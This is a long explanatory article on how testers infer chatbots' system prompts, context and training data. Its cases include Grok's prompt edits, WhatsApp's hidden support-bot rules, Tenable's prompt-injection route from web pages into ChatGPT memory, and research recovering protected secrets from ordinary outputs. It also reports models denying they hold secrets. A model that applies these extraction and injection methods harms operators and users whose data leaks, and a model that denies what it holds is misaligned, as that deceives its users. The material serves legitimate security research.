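After goblin mentions increased again with GPT-5.4, the company found that many of them were in replies to users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality with its own system prompt. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times as high as in other responses.

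The Nerdy prompt's request for playful language only partly explained why the model mentioned goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had also trained the model to adopt the style, using a reward signal in reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this signal favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without them. As training continued, the mentions increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. Some of the model's outputs then became training examples, which probably increased the mentions further.

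OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. When employees noticed the same habit in Codex, OpenAI added the rule to its prompt.

The obvious guess was right, but a tester could not have learned the rest of this history from the rule, including that the cause lay in training for a different product's optional personality. The rule could also easily remain in the prompt after a later model has lost the habit. Nor can a reader of the prompt tell whether OpenAI left an animal off the list because it had checked or because it had never thought of it. OpenAI had checked frogs, for example, and found that most of the mentions were legitimate.

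### Grok and the missing cause

OpenAI eventually explained the goblins. The prompt changes for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, are harder to reconcile with the company's account.

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts in May 2025, after what it called an "unauthorized modification" had made the chatbot raise "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Over the 4 July weekend, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, recounts, xAI added two instructions to the public prompt. Grok was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and was not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July it posted antisemitic comments on X and praised Hitler. By the dates that Neumann and colleagues took from the public file's history, xAI deleted the second instruction on 9 July.

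The timing makes that instruction an obvious possible cause, but it allowed such claims only if they were "well substantiated", and xAI put a similar permission back on 12 July. In a statement reproduced on the website *Groks instructies*, the company instead blamed an update to software upstream of the model. It said outdated code had left Grok susceptible for 16 hours to existing posts on X, including extremist ones. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the update had accidentally added an old instruction to the prompt.

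There may have been two different instructions. According to in.gr, the Washington Post described one that told Grok to say things as they are and not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. xAI deleted a different line from the public file on 9 July. If the instruction the Post described came from the outdated code, someone who read the public file on 7 July would probably have missed the more important instruction.

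The prompt edits seem to have had some effect. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the Times found updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of its test questions by 11 July. Answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, which suggests that the instructions only partly overrode what the model had learned in training. xAI also replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, so unless the Times tested the same model throughout, some of the shift may have come from the new model.

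Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions on controversial questions, although its prompt did not tell it to (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*). The programmer Simon Willison thought the most likely explanation was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. On 15 July xAI added a line requiring answers to come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, which Willison (2025) pointed out in the public prompt file. A tester who read the prompt the day before this change would have found no sign of the behaviour.

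A prompt also might not mention filters outside the model. On the evening of 8 July, Grok's account posted that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". If separate software did this, xAI could have changed the chatbot's behaviour without changing its prompt.

### The rules in WhatsApp's help pages

In October 2026, Wired reported that Meta had left instructions for WhatsApp's support chatbot in the code of its public help pages. According to РБК-Украина's *Скандальный слив кода*, Dan Saltman of the privacy company Redact examined 545 pages and found 102 hidden blocks of text on about 80 of them. Wired's journalists confirmed the text in copies archived on 9 October. Meta removed the blocks after Wired asked about them.

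Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026) gives several of the WhatsApp chatbot's rules. On the page about deleting an account, a section on what not to say barred the chatbot from recommending contact with a data protection authority or regulator. Other instructions prohibited it from mentioning privacy laws, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, even if the user raised them first. It was also barred from mentioning features Meta had not yet released.

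Joshua Breckman, a WhatsApp spokesman, said the instructions were meant for the chatbot and that a technical error had exposed them. His statement is better evidence of where the text came from than most extractions provide.

Meta's motive is less clear. Breckman said that the company wants its support chatbots to give advice about WhatsApp, not the law. That reasonably explains the ban on interpreting privacy law, since a model could easily get the law wrong and users might take its answer as Meta's position. It explains the rule about regulators less well, because telling someone where to complain requires no legal opinion. A tester can't tell from the text whether that rule was written to reduce complaints or out of legal caution.

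The text also doesn't show how the chatbot answered users. Wired verified that the instructions were in the pages, but neither account describes a test in which someone asked the chatbot about regulators. The chatbot might have followed the rule every time, or only when the question resembled the examples the rule's author had in mind. Many of the prompts that Yang and colleagues recovered contained an instruction to keep the prompt secret, which the model had plainly not followed.

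### Which version, and for whom?

The WhatsApp rules were attached to individual help pages. Meta presumably added a page's rules to the model's context when a question concerned that page, so a tester who extracted the chatbot's general system prompt might never have seen them. ChatGPT users who chose the Nerdy personality also had instructions that most other users did not. Two testers can therefore extract different but accurate texts from the same product on the same day.

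Prompts also change over time. Patsakis and colleagues found that Anthropic added or removed an average of 1,319 words with each new published prompt for its Sonnet models. In a sequence of leaked Claude prompts over a similar period, the average was 15,049 words. Some of that difference may come from real changes to the tool sections, which Anthropic mostly leaves out of its published prompts. But the leaks may also be missing different parts of the prompt, so a rule that is absent from a later leak may still have been in the prompt.

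### Testing whether a rule does anything

If the tester can edit the prompt, the effect of a rule is measurable. It is the difference

$$\Delta = P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{prompt with the rule}) - P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{same prompt without it}).$$

Codex users can compare answers with and without the goblin rule, because OpenAI published a way to start the program without it. The company gave no figures for the difference the rule makes. If goblins appeared in 4% of answers without the rule and 1% with it, a tester would need about 420 answers under each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

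A tester can't remove the rule from someone else's product. If the underlying model's developer offers direct access, the tester can instead send the same questions to that model without the operator's prompt. Suppose the shop's rule forbids medical advice about pets. If the model refuses to give a painkiller dose for a dog even without the shop's prompt, training may already enforce the rule, and the line in the prompt may be redundant. If the model answers but the shop's chatbot refuses, the cause could be the rule or a filter. The comparison assumes that the shop uses the same version of the model, which an outside tester often can't confirm.

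## How do testers work out what information a chatbot has in front of it?

The system prompt is often the same for every customer, but the rest of the context can change with each message. Besides the conversation, help pages and tracking record, the shop's application may add notes saved from past chats or a receipt the customer uploaded. In a long chat, the application may replace old messages with a summary. To find out whether one customer's details could reach another, or whether text on a web page could reach the model, a tester first has to work out what the model received and how it got there.

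### Planting harmless facts

Testers can learn much of what a chatbot has in front of it by planting harmless facts in their own accounts and seeing where they turn up later. Suppose a tester mentions in a chat that a tortoise called Bramwell eats at 6:40, saves a locker number, 418, to the chatbot's memory, and uploads a long document that gives a meeting room as 273. The model is unlikely to guess such arbitrary details, and each was planted in a different place, so a correct answer about any of them suggests which source the application used.

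| What the tester sees | Likely explanation | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| A fact from one chat comes up in a new chat | The application saved it to memory | The application searches past chats |
| The chatbot gives a fact at first, but not once the chat is long | The application dropped the old messages | The model received the fact but missed it |
| The chatbot still mentions a tortoise, but not its name or mealtime | A summary replaced the old messages | The model recalls long contexts poorly |
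| A fact from the document comes up only when the question uses the document's own words | The application retrieves extracts, not the whole document | The wording helped the model find the fact |
| The chatbot gives the old text of a web page that the tester has since changed | The application kept a copy of the page | The old text is still in the conversation |

The tester can often tell which of the two explanations is right by changing one more thing. For the first row, they could delete the original chat but keep the saved memory, then do the reverse. For the last row, they could ask about the page in a new chat.

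A correct answer is usually much stronger evidence than a failure to give one. Suppose the model gives the locker number 95% of the time when the number is in its context, and guesses it 0.1% of the time when it isn't. A correct answer is 950 times as likely when the number is in context, while a failure is about 20 times as likely when it isn't. In a very long chat, the model might find the number only 60% of the time. A failure would then be only 2.5 times as likely when the number is missing, so the tester would learn little from it.

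The pattern of failures can help testers tell whether the application dropped a message or the model failed to recall it. If the tester plants a fact in every tenth message and the application drops the oldest messages, the chatbot should miss every fact before a certain point. Poor recall would more likely leave scattered gaps, which might change when the tester asks again. But OpenAI gives priority to relevant messages as well as recent ones, so asking about a planted fact might cause ChatGPT to keep an old message that the tester expected it to drop.

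Some products divide the context between several models. *36 posts tagged “ai-assisted-search”* (Willison, 2026), a collection of blog notes, quotes Anthropic's description of Claude's Research feature. A lead model sends helper models to search, each with its own context, and they pass back only the most important material. The lead model also saves its plan to a separate memory, because the application cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. The model that writes the final answer may therefore cite a page without having received its full text. If a tester plants a fact on that page and the answer doesn't mention it, the tester can't easily tell whether the helper overlooked it or left it out of its report.

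### Memory and browsing in ChatGPT

*HackedGPT*, published by the security company Tenable in November 2025, describes how researchers used a harmless preference to learn what information a model had. They knew from ChatGPT's system prompt that the application adds saved memories to that prompt. They used an account with a saved memory asking for emojis in every response. When ChatGPT opened a web page, the text it returned had no emojis, and the model that wrote it identified itself as SearchGPT. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT used a separate, less capable model for browsing, with no access to the user's memories or conversation.

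Missing emojis alone would be weak evidence, because a model can fail to follow a preference it has received. The different name supports the conclusion, although models are often wrong about their own identity. For a stricter test, a tester could save an arbitrary fact to memory and ask both models for it many times.

Tenable also found that ChatGPT could answer a second question about a page without visiting it again, so the application apparently kept a copy. ChatGPT could save details to memory without being explicitly asked, too. This complicates the tortoise experiment, because a fact planted only in a chat may also end up in memory.

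The separation between the two models was incomplete because the browsing model's answer became part of the conversation, which ChatGPT read on the next turn. Text from a web page could therefore reach the model that had the user's memories and change those memories. Tenable reported the problems to OpenAI and worked with it to fix some of them. The researchers worked mostly with GPT-4o but confirmed that several of the problems remained in GPT-5. OpenAI may have changed this design since then.

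### Asking the chatbot directly

The simplest way to learn what a chatbot can access is to ask it. Akamai, a web security company, questioned public assistants on more than 170 websites, without using tricks or building up to the questions over several messages. It chose assistants built by specialist chatbot vendors because it expected them to be better protected than home-made ones.

| Question | Informative answers | What those answers said |
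|---|---|---|
| What can you do? | 85% | Tasks, products and workflows the assistant covers |
| What are you not allowed to do? | 40% | Categories such as internal systems or legal advice |
| Can you search documents or a knowledge base? | 54% | All said yes |
| Does your platform take in content from systems such as support tickets? | 56% | 37% of them said yes |
| Do you have access to private or confidential data? | 73% | All said no |
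| Can you take actions through tools or connected systems? | 45% | 24% of them said yes |

Akamai counted an informative "no" as a success, so the percentages don't all measure the same thing. Only about 11% of the tool questions (24% of 45%) led an assistant to say it had tools, whereas 54% of the knowledge-base questions led to a "yes". Many of the answers about capabilities are also ones a help assistant should give customers.

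An informative answer can be wrong. When Zheng and colleagues tried to extract prompts, some models named the wrong company as their developer, and they could be just as wrong about their tools. In some cases that Akamai reviewed by hand, an assistant denied having sensitive data but claimed to do tasks that seemed to require it. Akamai takes this as a sign that the model knew about the data and hid it. But an assistant that looks up orders, for example, may receive a customer's details only after it calls a tool, so its context may have contained nothing private when the tester asked. Akamai also inferred that the data existed partly from the assistants' descriptions of their tasks and tools, which may have been wrong too.

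Testers can check some of a chatbot's claims about its tools by asking it to use them. If it says it can open support tickets, the tester can request one and see whether a confirmation email arrives. If it says it can search the help pages, the tester can ask about a detail the company added to them last week, too recently for the model to have learned it in training.

Akamai describes its results as a lower bound because a determined attacker would ask better questions. That is reasonable for how often assistants will answer, but they may have revealed fewer true facts than the percentages suggest. Akamai also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells a filter that it says can detect this kind of questioning.

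### Traces outside the chat

In September 2025, website owners noticed strange entries in Google Search Console, a tool that shows which Google searches their pages appeared in. According to Jacobs, in *A ChatGPT glitch just leaked private prompts into Google Search Console*, some were entire ChatGPT prompts, often about personal or work problems.

Jason Packer, who founded an analytics firm, and Slobodan Manić, a web consultant, spent weeks reproducing the problem. The leaked queries began with the address of a page on OpenAI's website. Google had split the address into the words "openai", "index" and "chatgpt", so sites that ranked highly for those words saw the queries in their reports. Packer and Manić also found that a setting in one version of ChatGPT's interface made it search the web for nearly every prompt. A bug apparently added the page's address to the user's text, so the search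 query included both.

Packer argued that the queries must have gone through Google's ordinary search, because Search Console would not record queries sent through a private channel. According to heise online's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console*, OpenAI told reporters it had fixed a glitch affecting a small number of searches but did not directly confirm the finding.

The entries are good evidence that some users' words reached Google almost unchanged, which nobody could have learned reliably by asking ChatGPT. They are weaker evidence of who sent the searches. In August, *ChatGPT Using SerpApi To Scrape Google Search Results* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2025) had relayed a report from The Information that OpenAI got some Google results through SerpApi, a company that collects them automatically. If SerpApi ran these searches for OpenAI, the entries might have looked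 the same. Packer and Manić also could not tell from a query which results the application then added to the model's context.

Several clues that agree are more convincing than one. In March 2025 Willison wanted to know which search engine Claude's new web search used. Anthropic had just added Brave Search to its public list of companies that process data for it. When he asked Claude to search for pelican facts, its ten citations exactly matched Brave's results for the same query. When he pressed it, Claude also revealed a definition of its search tool that contained the name "BraveSearchParams". Claude could have invented that name, but all ten results are very unlikely to have matched by chance.

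Testers can also track a chatbot's behavior from outside and detect a change without learning what caused it. Promptwatch, a company that monitors chatbots' answers for marketing purposes, records the searches ChatGPT makes in response to a set of automated prompts. Willison reports that Promptwatch found the share of searches using an operator to limit results to a particular website was below 0.5% for weeks, then jumped to 16–17% on 8 August 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced an update to make ChatGPT's answers more reliable and focused. The update probably changed how ChatGPT searches, but OpenAI could have done this through the system prompt, the search tool or the model's training. When Promptwatch later reported that ChatGPT was using Reddit much less in its searches, Willison looked for a new instruction about Reddit in leaked system prompts and found none.

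### A secret number in ordinary output

A model can also give away part of its context while refusing to discuss it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested eight commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A system prompt gave each model a random number and told it never to reveal the number, hint at it or encode it. The researchers first asked for the number directly, using five requests and four secrets. The models refused all 160 times, and some denied having a secret. The researchers then gave them ordinary tasks, such as listing random numbers, and tried to infer the secret from the results.

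Testers describe the problem as a guessing game. A challenger secretly picks a context $c$ that either has a certain property or doesn't. The guesser chooses $k$ prompts from a permitted set, sees the model's reply to each one, and wins by correctly saying whether $c$ has the property. If the property doesn't affect the replies, no guesser can do better than chance.

The guesser can prepare by giving the same model secrets of their own choosing and recording how it replies. For a secret digit $d$, prompts $p_1, \dots, p_k$ and replies $r_1, \dots, r_k$, Bayes' rule then gives

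$$P(d \mid r_1, \dots, r_k) \propto P(d) \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(r_i \mid p_i, d),$$

treating the replies as independent once the secret is fixed. The first factor is how likely each digit was before the game. The others are how often the model gives such replies when its secret is $d$. A simple Bayesian decoder estimates them by counting how often each digit appears in the practice replies, and guesses the digit with the highest result.

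Fairoze and colleagues used this decoder as a baseline. They also trained small language models to predict the secret from the replies, and these models could pick up patterns that a digit count would miss.

### How avoiding a digit exposes it

Suppose a chatbot has one secret digit. When a user asks for random digits, it never prints the secret and chooses evenly among the other nine. After 40 digits, the chance that all nine have appeared, leaving the secret as the only one missing, is

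$$\sum_{j=0}^{9} (-1)^j \binom{9}{j} \left(1 - \frac{j}{9}\right)^{40} \approx 0.92.$$

Forty digits would therefore expose the secret about 92% of the time, and 20 digits about 36% of the time, even though the secret digit never appears in the chatbot's output.

Real models may avoid a secret only partly. With two-digit secrets, Claude Opus 4.6 printed the protected number about 63% less often than chance. If the toy chatbot avoided its digit to the same degree, the digit would make up 3.7% of the output instead of 10%. The tester's best guess would be the digit that appeared least often. That guess would be right only about half the time with 40 digits of output, but almost always with 400.

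Longer secrets are much harder to find this way. Even if the chatbot avoided its secret completely, the guesser would need about 700 random numbers to have the same 92% chance of finding a two-digit secret, and about 117,000 for a four-digit one. To reduce this problem, the researchers' adaptive decoder guesses one digit at a time and uses each guess to narrow the next request. Once it has the first three digits of a four-digit secret, only ten candidates remain.

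| Length of secret | Best results | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | 100% on six of the eight models | 10% |
| 2 digits | 100% on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| 4 digits | 82% on Claude Opus 4.6, 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | 41% of individual digits on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |

These figures are best cases, because the researchers report the most successful combination of task and decoder for each model. The adaptive decoder raised the rate of full recovery of four-digit secrets from 44% to 82% on Claude Opus 4.6, but on Gemini 3.1 Pro its rate was 23%, compared with 44% for the fixed tasks.

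The two-digit test had only 100 possible secrets, and every value tested had also appeared in the decoder's training data, which makes the result less impressive. An attacker could train on the same values, so the test was still fair. In a later experiment, the researchers kept ten values out of training and put three other numbers in the context. The decoder then recovered an average of 38% of secrets on Claude Opus 4.6 and 54% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 82% result is stronger evidence of a general pattern, because the researchers tested the adaptive decoder on secrets it had not seen in training.

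Some models leaked less. Fairoze and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast never exceeded chance with secrets of four digits or more. But they also report that the decoders got the first digit of an eight-digit secret right more than 30% of the time on every model except GPT-5.4 nano, which seems to conflict with the claim about Grok.

### Is suppression the cause?

The researchers think that the models leak because they avoid printing the number they have to protect, as in the toy case. They call this suppression and measure it for an $N$-digit secret as

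$$S = 1 - \frac{P(\text{secret})}{10^{-N}},$$

where $P(\text{secret})$ is the share of the $N$-digit numbers in the output that match the secret. A value of 1 means that the model never prints the secret, and 0 means that it prints it as often as chance would predict.

Several results support this explanation. When the context contained other numbers of the same length, the decoder recovered the protected number far above chance on four of the six models tested, but never the other numbers. On Claude Opus 4.6, it got 64% of digits right when the secrecy instruction was a long, emphatic policy. When the instruction was a single casual line, the model barely avoided the number and the decoder got 5%, below the 10% expected from guessing. A more forceful instruction may therefore make the secret easier to recover, although Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording. Training the decoder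 on only one wording may have lowered some of the scores for the others.

Across the eight models, suppressing the secret and leaking it had a rank correlation of 0.95. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between models that leak and models that don't. Among the three leakiest models the correlation was 0.50, but three data points are too few for that to mean much. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked more than GPT-5.4 despite suppressing the secret slightly less.

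Other results suggest that suppressing the exact number can't be the whole cause. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the decoder found the first digit of an eight-digit secret every time. If the model had avoided only that one number, the frequencies of first digits would hardly have changed, because ten million eight-digit numbers share each first digit. The model must have also avoided many similar numbers or leaked the digit in some other way.

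The researchers also gave six of the models 178 real users' prompts, with a one-digit secret in the context, and removed every digit from the replies. A decoder that used the meaning of the remaining text still identified the secret 61% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, and one that used the length of the response identified it 41% of the time on GPT-5.4. The decoders fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the secrets in the training data, so the original signal depended on the secret. Some of that signal may come from numbers written as words, which removing digits would leave in place. It's less clear why avoiding a digit would change the length of an answer.

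### What the guesser has to know already

A tester cannot use this method to read an unknown context. The tester has to know the secret's length, because the decoder produces a fixed number of digits. The context also has to single out the value as protected, because a general instruction to be discreet gives the model no particular number to avoid. The tester must also know which model the product uses, or a similar one, and be able to query it many times. Using August 2026 prices, the researchers estimated the one-time cost of preparing a decoder for Claude Opus 4.6 at $134 for two-digit secrets and about $5,000 for four-digit ones, which required 200,000 queries. A tester could then use the decoder against many products built on the same model.

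The experiments also used random numbers. People often choose dates or other patterns for real codes, which could make those codes easier or harder to recover. In a separate, active version of the attack, the researchers used prompt injection to make personal assistants encode a nine-digit identity number in their replies, and recovered complete numbers from two models.

Fairoze and colleagues also tried the passive method on saved memories of the kind a tester might plant. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections from 15 facts about a fictional user, asked it to do routine writing tasks, and trained a decoder to tell which facts had been in the context. The decoder detected 64% of the facts that were present but also flagged about 32% of those that were absent. A second model, which only looked for facts stated in the text, detected 8% of the present facts and wrongly flagged 2.4% of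 the absent ones. At the same false-alarm rate, the decoder detected 14%. In one case, it correctly inferred a memory about reading two books on adoption from an email about productivity at work that never mentioned them.

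## What do a model's outputs reveal about how it was trained?

A chatbot can also reproduce text that isn't in its context but was in its training data. Developers rarely publish this data, so testers have to infer its contents from the model's output. The strongest evidence is a long memorized passage. Oddities in the model's vocabulary are weaker evidence, although a related open-weight model can make them easier to interpret. Statistical tests of whether a particular text was in the training data are weaker still, and the model's statements about who made it are the weakest evidence.

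### The soul document

On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Richard Weiss tried to extract its system prompt. Willison (2025) recounts in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* that Weiss was used to Claude models inventing sections at the start of their prompts. This time, several answers included a section named "soul_overview", which seemed too specific to be invented. He regenerated the reply ten times, and the only difference he found was one missing parenthesis.

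Weiss then reconstructed a document of about 14,000 tokens describing the character and values Anthropic wanted Claude to have. He published it on the forum LessWrong, according to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character*.

The ten regenerations were better evidence than most consistency checks, which look only for similar meaning. If a model making up a text picked the same token as last time in 99% of cases, two versions of a 1,000-token passage would match word for word about once in 23,000 tries. But as with any consistency check, low randomness in sampling could produce the same agreement. Weiss also regenerated a single reply, so all ten versions followed the same conversation, and something earlier in it could have steered them all.

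Repetition also couldn't show where the text came from. Anthropic's published system prompt for the model was far shorter than 14,000 tokens, but leaked Claude prompts are often several times longer than the published ones, so an outsider could reasonably have suspected that the text came from an unpublished part of the prompt.

Amanda Askell, an ethicist at Anthropic, confirmed in early December that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, where a model learns to imitate example texts. Employees had nicknamed it the "soul doc", and Claude had evidently learned the name. Askell added that the extracted versions weren't always completely accurate, though most were fairly faithful. Willison had seen the text earlier but waited for her confirmation before writing about it.

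Anthropic published the full document on 21 January 2026 as Claude's constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that it is over 35,000 tokens long, about two and a half times the length of the text Weiss recovered. Askell had said in December that Anthropic was still revising the document, so it may have grown after Weiss extracted it. Comparing the two texts therefore can't show how much he missed or how accurate his extraction was.

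Security testers were particularly interested in a passage that told Claude to doubt claims of special permission that arrive through automated pipelines, and to watch for prompt injection. Willison suggests that this could help explain why Opus resists prompt injection better than other models. The passage may have helped, but the resistance could also come from other training, such as practice on simulated attacks.

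### Why recited training text is less exact

A model can repeat its system prompt by copying tokens from its context. To repeat a text that appeared only in its training data, it has to produce each token from its weights. Training on that text made the right tokens more likely, but training on everything else adjusted the same weights. The model may reproduce a passage almost word for word if it appeared many times in training, but only the substance of a passage that appeared once, or none of it.

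Errors can also build up, because each wrong word the model writes becomes part of the context for the rest of the recitation. If the developer trained the model on several drafts of a document, a slip could move it from one draft to another. The tester would then have a fluent text that matches none of the drafts.

Testers can often distinguish an operator's prompt from memorised text by changing the context. An operator's prompt affects only that operator's product, but testers should be able to recover memorised text from any product that uses the same model, or by calling the model directly with an empty system prompt. This isn't quite conclusive, because the model's provider may insert hidden instructions.

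### Tokens the model barely learned

Recitation depends on the model having learned a text well, but testers can also learn from what it learned badly. Before training a model, the developer builds a fixed vocabulary for its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, from strings that are common in a collection of text. Sometimes a string is common in that collection but rare in the model's training data, so it has its own token but the model hardly learns what the token means. Such tokens are known as glitch tokens. The most famous is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which Jessica Rumbelow identified in OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3.

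A model receives each token as a number, without its spelling, so it can't work out an unfamiliar token from its letters. When a user asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models use the same tokenizer as GPT-5, with about 200,000 tokens, and their weights are public. The weights include an embedding for each token, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. In September 2025 an independent analyst calculated the length of every embedding (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) and examined the longest and shortest.

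The English tokens with the longest embeddings included "accordingly", "code" and "Moreover". The analyst suggested that OpenAI might have finished training with reinforcement learning on code, or that training makes unusually large changes to the embeddings of words that are common in reasoning. Among tokens in other languages, many of the longest embeddings belonged to phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites.

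The analyst then asked GPT-5 and four related models to translate the Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and name their language, four times each. Of the 49 tokens in the published results, GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. Claude 4 answered correctly every time, so the phrases weren't too difficult.

Consistently correct translations are good evidence that a token was in a model's training data, since the model can't see how the token is spelled. Four tries is a small sample, though. One phrase appears twice in the results, and GPT-5 translated it correctly two or three times in one row and never in the other. The two rows may be for slightly different tokens, or the difference may be chance.

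Even a clear result doesn't show where a model learned the phrase. The models did better on phrases that had more search results on GitHub, a site for sharing code (rank correlation 0.448). GitHub hosts spam and lists of terms for moderation software to block, so OpenAI's models could have learned the name of an adult website without training on the website. They may also have learned some of the phrases from articles about this tokenizer's odd vocabulary.

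The embedding lengths are harder to interpret than the translations. Developers start embeddings at random values, and training changes them by amounts that depend on how often a token appears and how wrong the model's predictions are. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step. If a token's embedding has initial length $\lVert v_0 \rVert$ and never receives any other update, its length after $T$ steps is roughly

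$$\lVert v_T \rVert = (1 - \eta\lambda)^T \lVert v_0 \rVert,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. In principle, the group of very short embeddings in gpt-oss could reveal how many steps OpenAI trained for. In practice, a tester would have to know the other values, and halving the assumed learning rate would roughly double the estimated number of steps.

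By this reasoning, rarely used tokens should have short embeddings, but the strange Chinese tokens had long ones. The analyst noticed this problem but couldn't fully explain it. A long embedding is therefore a reason to investigate a token, but only weak evidence that it was common in training. The lengths also come from gpt-oss, so they can't show how OpenAI trained GPT-5, even though the two models share a vocabulary.

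### Testing a particular text

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular article, even if the model never recites it. The test measures whether the model predicts the article better than it would without having trained on it. Most methods need the probability that the model gave each token, which commercial services often don't provide.

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, estimate the probability a model gives each word of a text from the model's replies. They give the model the start of the text, ask for the next word, and repeat the request several times. If the text continues with "Tuesday" and the model answers "Tuesday" in seven of ten replies, the estimated probability is about 0.7. The method also gives partial credit for words with similar meanings, because ten replies will often miss the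 exact word. They average the logarithms of these estimates over the whole text to get a score, $\widehat{LL}_0$.

That score is a poor test on its own, since a model predicts clichés well whether or not it has met them before. Niu and colleagues therefore repeat the measurement twice. Once they put texts the model was not trained on in front of the article, which gives $\widehat{LL}_{\text{nm}}$, and once texts it was trained on, which gives $\widehat{LL}_{\text{m}}$. The final score is

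$$S = \frac{\widehat{LL}_{\text{nm}} - \widehat{LL}_{\text{m}}}{\widehat{LL}_0}.$$

All three values are normally negative, and values closer to zero mean better prediction. If an article scores −2.0 alone, −2.6 after unfamiliar texts and −2.1 after familiar ones, $S$ is 0.25. Unfamiliar texts tend to disrupt prediction more when the model has memorised the article, so a higher $S$ suggests that the article was in the training data.

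The method works mainly because of this comparison. In tests on Pythia-6.9B, an open model, with 64-token texts, the simple score ranked a training text above a new one 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the unfamiliar texts raised this to 77%, and adding the familiar ones raised it to 87%.

On commercial models, Niu and colleagues set the threshold so that the test wrongly flagged 5% of new texts. At that threshold, it correctly flagged 22.1% of training texts on Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67.3% on GPT-5-Chat, an average of 42.0%. Each group had about 113 texts, so the threshold depended on only five or six new texts, and the true error rate could differ noticeably from 5%. Testing each model took about 240,000 requests and cost $78 to $267.

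### What a positive result means

On average, the test catches 42.0% of the texts that were in the training data and wrongly flags 5% of those that weren't. Its usefulness depends on how many of the candidate texts were in the data. Suppose a tester checks 1,000 articles, 100 of which were in the data. The test flags 42 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900, so only 42 of the 87 flagged articles, or 48%, were in the data.

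| Share of candidates in the training data | A positive result is right | A negative result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 38% |
| 10% | 48% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.6% |

The reliability of a positive result also depends on the model. If one candidate in ten was in the training data, a positive result would be right 60% of the time on GPT-5-Chat but only 33% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5. Testers usually don't know this share, since it is part of what they are trying to find out.

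### Old text or training text?

These calculations assume that the test detects training texts, but it may partly be detecting older texts. The commercial results come from a benchmark that Yi and Li (2026) built from Wikipedia in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*. Its training texts describe events from 2015 and 2016, and its new texts describe events from March to September 2025. A model might predict the older texts better because it learned about those events from thousands of other pages, even if it was never trained on the texts themselves.

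Outsiders can't easily avoid this problem because they don't know which older texts a company left out of the training data. They can be sure a text is new to the model only if it was written after training ended.

Open models allow a fairer test because their developers have published the training data. When Niu and colleagues tested Yi and Li's method with Pythia-6.9B on the 2025 benchmark, it ranked a training text above a new one 89% of the time. Yi and Li report 65% for a version of Pythia of the same size on Wikipedia text from MIMIR, a benchmark that takes training texts and unseen texts from the same collection. Their score was lower even though they used 100 samples per word instead of ten. The benchmarks differ in other ways, but the drop suggests that much of the higher score reflected the age of the texts.

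The newer method also depends on choosing the right familiar and unfamiliar texts. When Niu and colleagues mislabelled six of the 14 texts, its performance on Pythia fell from 85% to 49%, which is no better than guessing. When the texts were correctly labelled but of the wrong kind (GitHub files in place of Wikipedia), performance was 57%. An outside tester will rarely have verified examples, but the method reached 75% with texts generated for the purpose.

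Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, had less success with commercial models. Their method tests whether a model was trained on a particular dataset. It has the model predict the next token at 16 chosen positions in each document, with and without similar documents from the same dataset placed before it. The added documents tend to improve predictions on new text but worsen them on text the model has memorised. On one patent from a small open model's training data, adding them corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11. On a patent from 2025, it corrected 10 and spoiled 1.

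Across 11 open models, the method ranked a training dataset above a new one 95% of the time. It still worked after post-training, with results unchanged or better for every model except OLMo 7B, where the rate fell from 91% to 86%. This matters for chatbots because post-training could in principle have hidden what a model learned earlier.

However, Lau and colleagues judged the results for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 unreliable. The models answered as assistants 93% of the time instead of continuing the text, and produced the expected token at only about 1% of positions. Results for two DeepSeek models and Kimi K2.6 were unclear, because datasets the models had very probably trained on scored about the same as text from 2026. The researchers think highly capable models predict common text so well that extra context changes too few answers to measure. They conclude that this kind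 of evidence can't prove a company used specific data.

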